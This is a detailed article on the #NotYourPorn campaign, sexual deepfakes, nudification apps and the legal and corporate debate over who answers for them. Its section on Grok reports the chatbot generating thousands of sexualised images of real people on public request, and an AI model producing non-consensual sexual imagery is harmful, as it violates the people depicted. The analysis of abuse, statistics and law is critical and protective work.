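# NotYourPorn and the debate over sexual deepfakes and nudification apps

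## The campaign and the tools it came to oppose

#NotYourPorn is a British campaign against image-based sexual abuse, which means taking, making, sharing or threatening to share intimate images of someone without their consent, whether the images are real or fabricated. Kate Isaacs founded it in 2019. It began with the pornography sites that hosted such material and later turned to sexual deepfakes: fabricated or altered images or videos that show a real person as naked or in a sexual act without their consent. People make these with artificial intelligence (AI), and the software is now within reach of anyone who has a phone.

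The campaign started after an iCloud hack, when intimate videos of Isaacs's best friend appeared on an adult website without the friend's knowledge, according to the notes for Cheap Chat's *#NotYourPorn*, a podcast episode with Isaacs. In 2020, someone put Isaacs's own face into a pornographic video.

Elena Michael is the campaign's co-founder and director. One Young World's *Elena Michael*, an admiring profile from a youth leadership organisation, describes a survivor-led movement that works for non-consenting adults, sex workers and under-18s. It says the campaign has supported more than 450 survivors, including the reality television star Georgia Harrison. In September 2024 #NotYourPorn joined a wider campaign, Stop Image-Based Abuse (hereafter the coalition), with the End Violence Against Women Coalition, the magazine Glamour UK, the Durham University law professor Clare McGlynn and a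 survivor of deepfake abuse who uses the name Jodie (End Violence Against Women Coalition, 2024). Imam Mazhari represented #NotYourPorn when the coalition took a petition to 10 Downing Street on 6 February 2026, according to McGlynn's *Image-Based Abuse Petition Delivered to 10 Downing Street* (2026).

It is unclear whether Isaacs still has a role. Press articles describe her only as the founder. In its statement on the day of the petition, the End Violence Against Women Coalition (2026) quotes Michael on behalf of #NotYourPorn and does not mention Isaacs. The same is true of the 2024 announcement. She may have stepped back, but neither she nor the campaign seems to have announced it.

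### The Pornhub removals of 2020

Profiles of the campaign tend to mention December 2020, when Pornhub took down every video uploaded by an unverified user. Some say this removed 10 million videos, and others say it removed 80% of the site's content. BuzzFeed News, citing a count by Vice, reported that the number of searchable videos fell from 13.5 million on Sunday night to 2.9 million by Monday afternoon, a drop of 10.6 million, or about 78.5%. *Why did Pornhub delete 80% of its videos?* (Dzafri, 2020) gives the same percentage. Christianity Today reported a drop of two-thirds because of an earlier count, taken when 4.7 million videos remained.

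Pornhub suspended the videos because it had not verified the people who uploaded them, and it made no finding about each video. The number of abusive videos is therefore harder to establish than the total removed. Users had filled the site with pirated pornography, feature films, gaming clips and a bootleg recording of the musical *Hamilton*. A notice on the suspended videos said they awaited verification, and a company representative said some might return. Metro's *Deepfake porn wreck lives* (2022) therefore overstates the campaign's effect by crediting it with the removal of 10 million non-consensual and child-abuse videos.

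Pornhub reported a smaller number in its first transparency report, which said it removed 653,465 items in 2020 for breaking its rules, according to Engadget. The removals included material showing minors and non-consensual material, but also violence and harm to animals. The figure is a poor measure of the true amount of abuse because moderators can count only what they find or what others report. In The Independent's *An activist tried to take down trafficking on Pornhub*, former employees and victims described slow reviews. One woman said videos posted by an abusive former boyfriend usually took days to come down and reappeared within hours.

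It is unclear how much #NotYourPorn contributed to the removals. One Young World credits them to an investigation of child abuse on Pornhub that the campaign carried out with The Sunday Times. The newspaper was looking into the site in early 2019, according to an anti-Pornhub advocate's testimony to Canadian parliamentarians, published on openparliament.ca. But the removals came well over a year later, at the end of ten days in which much else happened.

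On 4 December 2020, Nicholas Kristof's New York Times column *The Children of Pornhub* (2020) asked why Canada let the company behind Pornhub profit from videos of exploitation and assault. PYMNTS reported that he also pressed the card companies to follow PayPal, which had already stopped handling payments for the site. Four days later, Pornhub banned uploads from unverified users. On 10 December, Mastercard ended the use of its cards on the site and Visa suspended the use of its cards, according to the Associated Press' *Visa, Mastercard won't allow charges for services on Pornhub* (2020). Pornhub removed older videos from unverified users on 14 December.

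American pressure groups had also been campaigning against Pornhub. Earlier that year, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation had met Visa and Mastercard to ask them to stop doing business with it. Laila Mickelwait, of the Christian group Exodus Cry, ran a separate campaign called Traffickinghub, whose petition eventually gathered over a million signatures. Pornhub replied that these groups wanted to abolish pornography and had singled it out because it was an adult site, even though abusive material was also widespread on mainstream platforms such as Facebook. Some performers told BuzzFeed News that the card companies' decisions had halved their income. #NotYourPorn also opposed Pornhub, but it counts sex workers among the people it defends, so some of its aims differed from those of Exodus Cry.

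The more modest descriptions of the campaign's role fit this sequence best. The BBC's *Deepfaked* (October 2022) says Isaacs's activism contributed to the removals, and inews' *The world of deep fake porn* (2022) describes her as part of a larger campaign. The column and the threat to card payments look like the immediate causes. But Pornhub had banned new unverified uploads before the card companies announced their decisions, so those decisions can't explain everything. The earlier British reporting may have made the changes easier to bring about.

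### Why the campaign avoids "revenge porn"

Isaacs and Michael both object to the phrase "revenge porn" and instead use "image-based sexual abuse", a term from legal scholarship. McGlynn and Erika Rackley, of Birmingham Law School, had been arguing for the term well before #NotYourPorn existed. They argue that a criminal law exists partly to express society's condemnation of an act, and that it cannot do so under the wrong label. McGlynn told Legal Cheek (2017) that the newer term avoids the problems of both "porn" and "revenge" and also covers abuses such as upskirting, which the older one leaves out. Durham University describes the change as shifting attention from perpetrators' motives to the harm victims suffer.

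The word "revenge" in "revenge porn" wrongly implies that the victim did something to provoke the act. Mallinson and Wadia make this point in *S5E8 Image-Based Sexual Abuse*, a podcast episode with Michael as a guest, and add that "porn" plays down the severity of the crime. "Revenge" also misdescribes the motive in many cases. A deepfake maker who spoke to the BBC under the name Gorkem had no grudge against the people he targeted. He began with celebrities, for his own gratification, then moved on to colleagues he barely knew, and then took paid commissions.

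Madelaine Thomas sold intimate pictures to clients on the understanding that the pictures were for them alone, and six months later found some of them on a pornography site. Her case did not involve a vengeful former partner either. She never went to the police, partly because she was not sure a crime had taken place. Her account appears in Byline Times' *How The Media Is ‘Economically Exploiting’ Survivors of Image-Based Sexual Abuse* (2025), where Michael calls the older term, "revenge porn", "incredibly derogatory" and too narrow. Michael argues that it leaves out people who secretly watch others or who resell, repost or fabricate images, and so limits the public's idea of who can be a survivor and who can be a perpetrator.

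Michael also says there that a face-swapped deepfake often has two victims, a point news coverage frequently misses. One is the person whose face it shows. The other is the performer whose body it uses, usually a sex worker, who agreed only to the original scene.

The old phrase has been hard to replace. The main British support service is still called the Revenge Porn Helpline, and #NotYourPorn's own advice to victims, which the BBC printed, sends them there. The newer term is difficult to defend in a different way because it is so broad. It covers fabricated pictures as well as stolen ones, and people who make deepfakes deny that the two do comparable harm. Isaacs has had to argue that they do.

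### Three kinds of tool

Three kinds of software produce sexual deepfakes. They differ in what they require from the user and in their intended purpose.

A face-swap app puts one person's face on another person's body in a photograph or video. The program uses pictures of a face to estimate how it would look at other angles and with other expressions, then draws it over the face in existing footage. To make a sexual deepfake, the user needs pictures of the target and a sexual image or video of somebody else. Early programs needed many pictures, which probably helps explain why celebrities were the first targets. According to Metro, celebrity deepfakes appeared on Reddit in 2017. Face-swapping has many harmless uses, and app makers sell it as entertainment.

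A nudification app (or nudify app) turns a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude or sexual image. The user does not need to find a second video, because the developers have already trained the underlying model on large numbers of pictures of bodies. The model generates a plausible body, so the image reveals nothing about the person's real body, although it can look as if it does.

*New Study Examines Features and Policies for 29 AI 'Undressing' Apps* (Bernard, 2025) summarises the researcher Kaylee Williams's study of these services. Users need no skill and often just one photograph of a face. Of the 29 services, 26 had a free trial or a free tier. All of them could produce sexual images of women, but only 12 could produce them of men. When given a picture of a man, the rest returned a body with female sex characteristics, which suggests that the developers had trained their models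 mainly on images of women. Williams excluded apps that did not appear to exist primarily for making non-consensual images, so her results can't be generalised to all image software.

General-purpose image generators are AI systems that produce or edit images of any kind. Developers train them on enormous collections of pictures, typically paired with descriptions, so that they can turn a typed request into an image. A system that can change the colour of someone's coat can, in principle, also show that person naked, unless the developer has taken steps to prevent it. The user has to type a request and, to target a real person, usually supply a photograph.

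The best-known case is Grok, the chatbot tied to Elon Musk's social network X. From late December 2025, users publicly asked it to alter photographs people had posted of themselves. Genevieve Oh, a researcher who studies deepfakes, analysed 24 hours of its output and counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). 404 Media's *The Most Dejected I've Ever Felt* puts the total at about three million sexualised images across the last week of 2025 and the first week of 2026. At one point in its February statement, the End Violence Against Women Coalition turned this into three million women and children victimised, which does not follow, because one person can appear in many images. "Sexualised" is also a broader category than fake nudes, and the coalition acknowledges in the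 same statement that a plain bikini picture might fall outside the new law.

The boundary between these kinds of tool is blurred because developers can adapt a general-purpose model only to undress people. Indicator, a publication about online deception, places the turning point in 2023, when general-purpose models let anyone with an internet connection and one photograph target any woman.

Before that, making a deepfake had already come to require much less skill. Face-swapping was at first expensive and out of most people's reach, inews reported. Around 2019, when the government first drafted its online safety bill, people still thought deepfaking required training, according to the BBC. Three years later the journalist Jess Davies made a deepfake of herself in about eight seconds for a BBC documentary. By her account one photograph was enough, and the app she discussed was rated 12 and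 above in Apple's store, though she conceded that such results might not look very realistic. In 2023 the firm Security Hero estimated that a 60-second pornographic video could be made for free from one clear image in under 25 minutes, according to PoliticsHome. That figure and Davies's probably describe different products. By the start of 2026 a user of X could type a request under a stranger's photograph and wait for the reply. SWGfL, the charity that runs the Revenge Porn Helpline, says anyone can now commit in a few minutes abuse that once took technical skill.

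In 2017, a person making a sexual deepfake did much of the work himself. By 2026, he might supply only one photograph and one sentence to an app he had found through a store or an advertisement, and a company's model would do the rest. This raises the question of whether the user, the maker of the tool, or the companies that distribute and advertise it should answer for a sexual deepfake. X has put the responsibility on the user. A spokesperson quoted in the encyclopedia article *Grok sexual deepfake scandal* said that anyone who prompts Grok to make illegal content will face the same consequences as someone who uploads it. Isaacs told the BBC in 2022 that companies that do not spend money and time on keeping sexual abuse out of their apps are "culpable". Early in 2026, Indicator reported that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, was still making money from nudification apps.

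## Isaacs's case that sexual deepfakes are abuse and that companies share the blame

Isaacs bases her case largely on what happened to her. She told inews that in late 2020 people on Twitter (now X) began putting her face into pornographic pictures. They then used footage from television interviews she had given as a campaigner to put her face on a performer in a sex video. People tweeted that she wanted to get rid of pornography only because she was ashamed of a tape of her own. Someone published her home and work addresses below the video, and commenters threatened to follow her home, rape her and post a film of it. A colleague reported all this to Twitter, which took it down. Isaacs deleted her account and stepped back from campaigning for a time. She never found out who had made the video.

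She first spoke about it publicly in October 2022, in an interview with the BBC, which was showing Jess Davies's documentary *Deepfake Porn: Could You Be Next?* Most of her argument comes from that interview and others she gave around the same time.

### Her argument

Isaacs argues that the wrong lies in using her identity without her consent, so it doesn't matter that the body in the video belonged to someone else. She also told Metro that her reputation was at risk because she knew the body wasn't hers but nobody else did. When viewers know that an image is fake, it does less damage to the person's reputation, but it is still made without their consent. For example, X users got Grok to produce pictures of Daisy Dixon, a philosophy lecturer at Cardiff University, in a bikini and lingerie. The requests were public, so probably few people mistook the results for photographs. Dixon still called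 it an assault and said that someone had "hijacked your digital body", according to AFP's *UK woman felt 'violated, assaulted' by deepfake Grok images* (2026).

Before her first television appearance, Isaacs deleted any picture on her phone that could be used against her, but the interviews themselves supplied the material for a deepfake. The Mirror's *My stomach dropped after I saw internet clip with my face* (2023) reported her conclusion that every woman with a picture of herself online is a potential victim. If she is right, the old advice never to take an intimate picture does not protect women from deepfakes, and victims cannot be blamed for ignoring it.

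Isaacs believes her attackers made the video to punish and silence her. She told Metro that they chose something to "fit my crime", putting her into pornography because she had interfered with pornography they enjoyed. The tweets about a secret tape make this a reasonable reading of her own case. So does the timing, if inews is right that the video followed the Pornhub removals, though other accounts give only the year.

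That motive is harder to attribute to deepfake makers in general. Gorkem, who had no grudge against his targets, is an obvious exception. Sophie Maddocks, who researches image-based abuse at the University of Pennsylvania, told Reissman in *What Is Deepfake Porn and Why Is It Thriving* that pornographic deepfakes are often meant to silence and shame women. She infers this from who the targets are.

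Evidence about who is targeted is now much better, at least among politicians. In *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, Shultz (2026) checked 5,872 sitting members of national parliaments in the European Union and found 138 women and nine men who appeared in deepfake pornography or were associated with it. After he adjusted for age, prominence, political leaning and other factors, women were 33 times more likely than men to be affected. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched for all 720 members of the European Parliament and found that 46 women and four men were affected.

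"Associated with" is a broad category. Only eight of those 50 members had manipulated sexual images of them live online, and all eight were women. Twenty-two appeared on "gateway" pages, which place a politician's biography or portrait beside a link to a nudification app. Both audits found that prominence increased exposure. That could be because the makers want to punish women for speaking in public, or because they simply want to see famous faces.

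A deepfake can silence someone whatever its maker intended. Cara Hunter, a Northern Irish politician, learned a couple of weeks before her 2022 election that a sex video supposedly showing her was circulating. A man who had seen it stopped her in the street and asked for oral sex. She kept canvassing but felt unable to speak about it publicly. Hunter still doesn't know whether the video was a deepfake or a clip of a performer who looked like her.

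Isaacs's case against companies starts with how easy the tools are to find. "It's not the dark web, it's in the app stores," she told the BBC when the concern was face-swap apps. Her complaint still applies. Sherman (2026), in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*, writes that both companies still offer Grok, along with more than 400 apps that Wired found could be used to make deepfakes. Sherman, a campaign director at the women's group UltraViolet, also cites a Tech Transparency Project estimate that Apple and Google made $3.9 billion in revenue from nudification apps. But she counts Grok as one of these apps, and people pay for Grok for many other reasons, so the figure is a poor guide to what the stores earn from sexual deepfakes.

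App stores are only part of the problem. Shultz says that production has become harder to see over the past year, after several large deepfake sites closed, and that people often use tools they have downloaded to their own computers. Apple and Google have little control over those tools. Their stores probably matter most for casual users, who would not go to that trouble.

Isaacs told the BBC that any app "should be able to detect sexual content", and that a company which has not put resources into preventing abuse is "deliberately irresponsible". The second standard is about effort, so a developer who tried seriously and failed would seem to meet it. "Deliberately" is a strong word for a firm that never considered the risk, although by 2022 it would have been hard for the maker of a face-swap app to be unaware of it. Her demand for detection suits face-swap apps quite well, because the software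 would only have to refuse sexual footage, without working out who had consented. It would also stop adults from putting themselves into sexual scenes, a drawback she doesn't discuss.

She applies a similar standard to social media companies and pornography sites. She told inews that they are businesses operating in the UK and should answer for what they do there. Twitter removed the posts about her, but the 13 victims interviewed in *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury* (Qiwei, Kennon and colleagues, 2025) described opaque reporting systems and inconsistent responses that led to no meaningful action. That sample is too small to show how often this happens.

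Isaacs also complains that Parliament moves too slowly. When she gave these interviews, no UK law referred directly to deepfakes, and in England and Wales sharing an intimate image was a crime only if the sender meant to cause distress. The offence of creating sexual deepfakes came into force more than three years later. On 2 December 2026 ministers were still asking for evidence about "emerging forms" of abuse, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Call for evidence launched into online image abuse* (2026).

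Isaacs saw that slow lawmaking was only part of the problem, since few complaints led to a charge. The Mirror reported that police had received 23,672 complaints about the sharing of private sexual images since 2015 and that 846 of them, about 3.6%, had led to a charge. Isaacs blamed the need to prove malicious intent and said that hardly anyone knew the law. In October 2026 the campaign and two legal partners filed a formal complaint about policing across England and Wales. #NotYourPorn's *Super-complaint* gives a charging rate of 4.5% for 2025 across 39 forces, even though new offences had come in by then. The two rates cover different forces and different offences, so the small rise is weak evidence that charging has improved.

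Shultz found something similar across Europe, where politicians in countries with deepfake laws were no less exposed than those elsewhere. He blames weak enforcement. Some of the laws are also very new, and old material lingers. Google still returned 47 records from one large site more than a month after the authorities seized it. Gorkem told the BBC that he would stop if he could be traced, and tracing him depends on the police as much as on Parliament.

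### The deepfake makers' defence

The BBC presented the opposite view through Gorkem and the anonymous owner of the largest deepfake pornography site, which had about 13 million visitors a month. Gorkem said a woman could simply explain that the video was fake "and get on with their day". The site's owner said deepfakes didn't require consent because they are fantasies, and that making them was acceptable as long as nobody passed them off as real. He would not host deepfakes of "ordinary" women, but he thought celebrities, influencers and politicians could brush them off.

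Isaacs told Metro this was one of the most ridiculous things she had ever heard. She said people no longer have a virtual life separate from their real one, and a woman whose nude pictures leak can lose her job. Taking someone's identity and making money from it in this way without their consent, she said, is "still sexual violence".

Part of this disagreement is factual. The makers say a fake does no harm once the victim has denied it, but their own statements partly contradict this. Gorkem accepted that some women could suffer psychologically. The site's owner admitted that it was no longer easy to tell which videos were manipulated, so viewers could be deceived even if nobody intended it. He also spared ordinary women, which he would have had no obvious reason to do if consent were irrelevant. In Isaacs's case, many people found the story about the secret tape believable, and denying it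 would not have made the published addresses private again.

The moral disagreement is harder to settle. Suppose a man makes a sexual deepfake of a colleague, shows it to nobody, and she never learns of it. She suffers no distress and her reputation is intact, so Isaacs's points about jobs and gossip don't apply. Only Isaacs's claim about identity does, and Isaacs says little to defend it. She comes closest when discussing Dina, a woman in the documentary whose close friend at work had commissioned deepfakes of her. Isaacs said that he wanted to fantasise about Dina as realistically as possible, and that the technology let him do it without her consent.

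A defender of the makers could reply that nobody needs permission to fantasise, and that using a computer doesn't change this. McGlynn answers that a fantasy stays in someone's head, while a file can be shared on purpose, by accident or by a hacker. This risk is a good reason for the law to forbid making the file, but it doesn't settle whether a file that never gets out wrongs the person in it. Isaacs's position requires that it does, which the makers deny.

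### The 60% and 96% figures

Isaacs told Metro that around 60% of the content on mainstream pornography sites "appears to be non-consensual". She called this a rough estimate and gave no method, and no study seems to have tested it. Her examples were women dressed as schoolgirls and rape fantasies, which consenting performers may have staged. The figure is therefore at most an impression of how much pornography depicts a lack of consent, and is useless as an estimate of how much records abuse. It also blurs a distinction the rest of her argument depends on, because a performer who agreed to act in a scene is in a very different position from Isaacs.

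The claim that 96% of deepfakes are pornographic is better sourced, although news outlets have reported it carelessly. The BBC credited the cybersecurity company Deeptrace, while Metro credited Queen Mary University of London. Reissman traces it to Deeptrace's research from 2019, when there were 14,678 deepfake videos online. All of the pornographic ones featured women. The BBC said that 96% of "all deepfakes" are non-consensual pornography, but the figure comes from a count of videos only.

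According to The Mirror's *The real women whose faces have been used by AI* (2024), a 2023 report from Home Security Heroes put the share higher, at 98%, and found that 99% of the people targeted were women and that the number of deepfake videos had risen 550% since 2019. Commentators still use both sets of numbers. The writer Laura Bates, quoted in shado magazine, gives the 96% figure, while Odanga Madung, a technology and human rights fellow at Harvard, repeats the 98% figure in an essay on Grok.

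Any such percentage depends on where the researchers looked. Videos on a website devoted to deepfake pornography are easy to count, whereas deepfakes made as jokes or scams are scattered across social media. Both studies also counted videos, but much of what Grok and the nudification apps have produced consists of still images. Most of the deepfake videos researchers found in 2019 and 2023 were sexual and showed women, though the exact share in 2026 is unknown.

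Surveys are a better way to measure how many people have been affected. Outrage Magazine's *One in 15 adults experienced AI-generated image-based abuse* reports a November 2026 study in which 7% of adults had experienced at least one form of this abuse since turning 18. Isaacs says that this is mostly a crime by men against women, and the part about victims is well supported. The evidence includes the audits of politicians and the super-complaint, in which women and girls account for 98.9% of reported images, though that figure includes real pictures as well as fabricated ones.

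### Incident 904 and the AI-risk debate

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, lists Isaacs's case as *Incident 904*. The entry links to eight news reports published between 2022 and 2024, including one from The Mirror that retold her story after deepfakes of Taylor Swift had spread online. All eight rely on Isaacs's own account, and several repeat the same interviews, so they are not independent confirmations. The entry is dated 21 October 2022, when the reporting began, but according to an editor's note, the timing of the event itself remains unclear.

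An automated system filed the case under "Malicious Actors & Misuse", one of seven categories in a scheme for classifying AI risks. The label fits the unknown Twitter user who posted the video better than it fits Isaacs's complaint about companies, because "misuse" implies that the tool was fine until someone abused it. The entry lists the alleged makers of the system only as "deepfake technology developers", since nobody knows which software was used. Her case therefore provides no evidence against any particular app. For that part of her argument, she relies on what was in the app stores two years later.

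Maddocks thinks the early debate about deepfakes focused on the wrong threat. She told inews that people worried about a forged presidential address when it was already fairly obvious that deepfakes were mainly used for sexual abuse. She attributes this to a wider failure in politics and the media to take sexual violence against women seriously. According to Vogue Singapore, Adam Dodge, a lawyer who founded the anti-abuse group EndTAB, made a similar complaint about early American bills, which mostly dealt with candidates during election campaigns.

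That has changed. ControlAI, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, names sexual imagery alongside fraud and misinformation as a use of deepfakes. The UK government's AI Security Institute supported the research for ISD's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026), a six-month project on how gendered deepfakes spread and which tools and platforms sustain them. Fortune (2026) reported that by 6 January 2026, within about two weeks of the start of the Grok episode, officials in Britain, France, India, Malaysia and Brazil had criticised X or demanded action. The audits of European politicians also suggest that political and sexual deepfakes were never clearly separate categories, since a sexual deepfake of a woman in parliament belongs to both.

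### The objection to "deepfake porn"

McGlynn objects to the term "deepfake porn" for some of the same reasons that she objects to "revenge porn". She argues that pornography generally means legitimate material made with consent, so the word makes it harder for victims to describe what happened to them. She also dislikes "deepfake", because "fake" suggests that the harm is unreal and because an early maker of these videos coined the word. She prefers "sexual digital forgery", but often writes "sexually explicit deepfakes" so that people will understand her.

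The term "forgery" emphasizes deception, so the owner of the deepfake site could answer that a video labelled as fake deceives nobody. Isaacs avoids that reply by emphasizing consent.

Researchers have not settled on a replacement for the term "deepfake pornography". Döring and Le (2026) still define and use it, and list "AI-generated Image-Based Sexual Abuse" among their keywords. Maddocks gives a reason to keep a neutral term. She told Reissman that making fake erotic images is not inherently bad, and that deepfake pornography counts as abuse when the person shown has not consented. On that usage, an adult who put their own face into a sex scene would have made deepfake pornography without harming anyone.

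### What the campaign has said about nudification apps and Grok

Isaacs, Michael and Mazhari seem to have made no public statement specifically about nudification apps or Grok. Isaacs's 2022 remarks concern face-swap apps and apps in general. In the super-complaint of October 2026, the campaign says that rapid AI innovation is helping abusers find new ways to create and spread material, but Michael's statement there is about the police. The strongest comments on Grok have come from the campaign's allies. One of them, Davies, who presented the 2022 documentary and is not a spokesperson for #NotYourPorn, accuses technology executives of making money from online harm while women suffer the consequences.

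Isaacs's standard applies to Grok with little change, by asking how much its developer spent on preventing this use and whether that was enough. Madung similarly frames the issue as whether the AI system will refuse.

Nudification apps need a different argument, because their purpose is to produce sexual content and it makes little sense to ask whether the company has invested in keeping it out. Indicator reports that more and more of these services can turn a single photograph into a picture of the person in a sexual pose or a short explicit video, and that they charge for this through subscriptions or coins. Since their developers are selling the abuse rather than neglecting a risk, Isaacs's word "deliberately" fits them better than it fits the face-swap companies she was talking about.

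## Who should answer for nudification tools

Isaacs blames companies that put no effort into keeping sexual abuse out of their products, and her campaign's complaint about policing shows that it also wants the police to pursue users. Others in the debate focus on a single measure: punishing the person who makes the image, banning tools built for undressing people, putting duties on the businesses that bring those tools their customers, or requiring safeguards in general-purpose image generators. A country can do all of these, and English law now does a little of each. People disagree about which measures would reduce the number of sexual deepfakes and how much lawful software they would restrict.

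### Punishing the user

The user is best placed to know whom a picture shows and whether she agreed to it. Software can't detect consent from a photograph. X likewise put responsibility for Grok's pictures on the people who requested them.

In South Korea, users face up to seven years in prison for creating a sexual deepfake and up to three for buying, saving or watching one, according to Bailie's (2026) briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly, *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*. Since February 2026, it has been an offence in England and Wales to make a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to make one. Only magistrates' courts can try this offence.

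The main difficulty is the number of requests. ISD counted more than 428,000 posts on X between November 2025 and 1 April 2026 that asked Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance. Not all asked for nudity, and Grok did not comply with every request. But the police bring charges in few of the cases that victims already report, and they could not work through even a small fraction of that number. These requests were also public, whereas someone who uses a nudification site at home may leave nothing for the victim to find.

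The law still needs to reach users, because some of the software has no company behind it that could refuse them. Closing every commercial nudification site would not stop the people who use it. ISD describes how people on the message board 4chan follow a guide, download a free image model, run it on their own computers and share the results through anonymous websites. On one 4chan board, 43% of the posts ISD collected were explicit requests to nudify someone. Users call the people who fulfil these requests "wizards", and one argued that the pictures can't be illegal because the naked version doesn't exist.

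### The ban on purpose-built tools

The case for a ban is that one nudification service can have millions of customers and hardly any innocent use. In March 2026 ISD found 181 websites that would turn a photograph of a real person into a sexual picture or video. Together they had about 40 million unique visitors a month, and the most popular had 9 million. These are modelled estimates, and someone who visited three sites was probably counted three times. Starting from 28 sites, ISD also found at least a dozen groups of domains that each appeared to share an operator, so one successful prosecution could close several sites.

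The UK government backed a ban on nudification tools, as did the Children's Commissioner for England and the Internet Watch Foundation, which works to remove child sexual abuse images from the internet. Two ministers told the opposition in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026) that the offence would target the people and companies that design, supply and profit from the tools.

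Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* created this tool offence by adding sections 66I to 66L to the Sexual Offences Act 2003. The offence came into force on 29 June 2026. Under section 66I, a person commits a crime by making or adapting a thing "for use as a generator of purported intimate images", or by supplying or offering to supply one. A purported intimate image is, roughly, a fabricated picture or film that looks like a real one of an adult in an intimate state. The thing need only help to create such an image, and it can be a program, a service or information in electronic form, so the offence covers websites and bots as well as apps.

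Making a generator is a crime even if the maker never gives it to anyone. Using someone else's generator is not a crime under this section, but it can be one under the creation offence.

Prosecutors have to show that a reasonable person, looking at all the circumstances, would think the supplier was providing the tool for making images without consent. They do not have to prove what the supplier intended. The supplier has a defence if it can prove that it took "all reasonable steps" to prevent that use. This is close to Isaacs's test, though a company could spend a lot of money and still miss an obvious step. Separate defences protect people investigating crime, members of the security services, and the communications regulator Ofcom.

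Hanson and Levitt wrote that the offence covers all intimate image generators, whether or not people use them with consent. It therefore covers a service for adults who want fake nudes of themselves. Its supplier would have to rely on the defence, presumably by checking that the customer is the person in the photograph.

Under English law, the maximum penalty for supplying a nudification tool is three years in prison, an unlimited fine, or both, which is heavier than the maximum for using one. Offenders sentenced to at least 12 months in prison are also subject to the rules on sex offender registration. If a company commits the offence, directors and managers who consent to it or connive at it are also guilty.

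According to Hanson and Levitt, the offence applies only in England and Wales. It does cover acts abroad by UK nationals and companies formed under UK law, but section 66I has no equivalent rule for foreign companies. A court might decide that a foreign site supplies its tool in England by serving customers there, but the police would still have to reach the people who run it. Sites that host pornography have had to verify the ages of British users since July 2025, yet of the 163 nudification sites that ISD could reach from the UK in April 2026, only two did so.

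The Home Office issued guidance for the police, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), on 15 October, three and a half months after the offence took effect. The ten-page document is for chief officers, including those of the transport, defence and nuclear police. It is non-statutory, so it can advise officers on the four sections but cannot change what the sections mean.

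### A nudification site and an ordinary image editor

If a website shows a clothed woman beside a naked version of her and invites visitors to upload a photograph of anyone they like, it is a service for creating purported intimate images, and a reasonable person would understand that from its sales pitch. Offering a free trial counts as offering to supply the service. The operator's only realistic defence would be that it took all reasonable steps to prevent non-consensual use, and a line in the terms of service would hardly be enough. Some of the Telegram bots that ISD examined displayed instructions to obtain consent, but none seemed to have a way of checking whether users had done so.

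Finding the right defendant is harder. One of the busiest sites in ISD's study operates through an English company, whose registered address is a home in Norwich, and a Belizean one, and its users agree to terms under Estonian law. The tool offence can apply to the English company wherever it acts. But the business uses one company to collect the money and another to provide the service. The Belizean company could argue that it doesn't supply the tool in England, and the English company, if it only collects the money, could argue that it doesn't supply the tool at all.

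People may buy a general image editor to retouch holiday pictures, and some users may find a way to undress people with it. A reasonable person probably wouldn't think that the developer supplies the editor for that use, so the developer would not need a defence. Kingsley Napley, a law firm, similarly reads the offence as aimed at software designed to strip clothes. The developer would be in a weaker position if it advertised the undressing, or if it learned that this had become a main use and changed nothing.

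Grok is somewhere between the two. Its developer, xAI, offers it as a general chatbot but added a "Spicy Mode" for adult content to Grok's website in August 2025. In December, users could get sexualised pictures of strangers without any special trick. xAI can't face charges under the tool offence for what it supplied in January, before the law took effect, but anything it has supplied since 29 June could fall under the offence.

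In SWGfL's *Revenge Porn Helpline Warns About the Continued Threat of Nudification Apps*, the helpline worried that the ban would be too narrow, because an early proposal covered only tools "designed exclusively" for nudification. It expected providers to say that undressing people was not their main feature. The final wording of section 66I largely meets this objection, because it drops "exclusively" and a nudification site cannot avoid the ban by adding a few photo filters.

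However, the new test is less precise, which puts lawful software at risk. Fashion businesses use clothes-changing tools that people can also misuse to make sexual images, and their developers can't be sure which steps a jury will think reasonable. Baroness Levitt, the justice minister, acknowledged this kind of danger when she urged peers not to "legislate in haste", according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026). Most developers could probably protect themselves by blocking all nude images, so the burden falls mainly on those who want to serve consenting adults.

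Sophie Mortimer of the helpline said the real test would be whether images come down faster and investigations and prosecutions increase. The available traffic figures all date from before the ban took effect, so they can't show whether it has worked.

### App stores, advertisers, hosts and payment firms

If the operators are abroad, the government can instead pressure the large companies they depend on. These companies have known addresses, and most already have rules against nudification tools.

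In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, identified 55 apps on Google Play and 47 in Apple's store that could digitally undress women. ISD reports that the apps had more than 705 million downloads and had earned $117 million. Those totals include other uses of the apps, so they overstate the demand for undressing. Both stores removed most of the apps after the investigation. ISD still found others in March, but the same searches returned nothing in June.

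App stores can evidently remove apps that advertise themselves as nudifiers once someone points them out. Photo editors and face-swap apps are harder to police because their names and descriptions don't show that they can be used for nudification. ISD wants the government to bring app stores fully under the Online Safety Act 2023, which would make them assess such risks in advance. For now, only services such as social media and search engines have to do so.

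The tool offence may put some pressure on app stores anyway. Section 66K protects an internet service that stores a generator for a user only if the service did not know what the generator was and removes it promptly on finding out. If that rule covers app stores, a published list of nudification apps could end their protection for every app listed.

Advertising has attracted more attention than its share of the traffic justifies. Indicator (2025) found at least 9,156 advertisements for 11 nudification tools on Facebook and Instagram after 10 September 2025, and more than 25,000 over the year. Yet when ISD analysed 161 million visits to the ten most popular sites, display advertising accounted for 2.7% and social media for 3.6%. Facebook and Instagram sent about 855,000 visitors, or roughly 0.5%. More than half of the visits were direct, and a quarter came from ordinary search results. These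 percentages may understate the effect of advertising, because someone who discovers a site through an advertisement and later types in its address counts as a direct visitor.

Search engines seem at least as important as advertisers. ISD found links to nudification tools on the first page of results on Google, Bing and Yahoo, often through articles that ranked the "best" ones, including an article on a crochet website.

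The ten sites on Indicator's list had just over 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier. The ten on ISD's list had about 54 million visits a month that winter. The two totals can't be used to measure growth because the lists differed, and ISD's included face-swap and image-editing sites that could produce sexual images.

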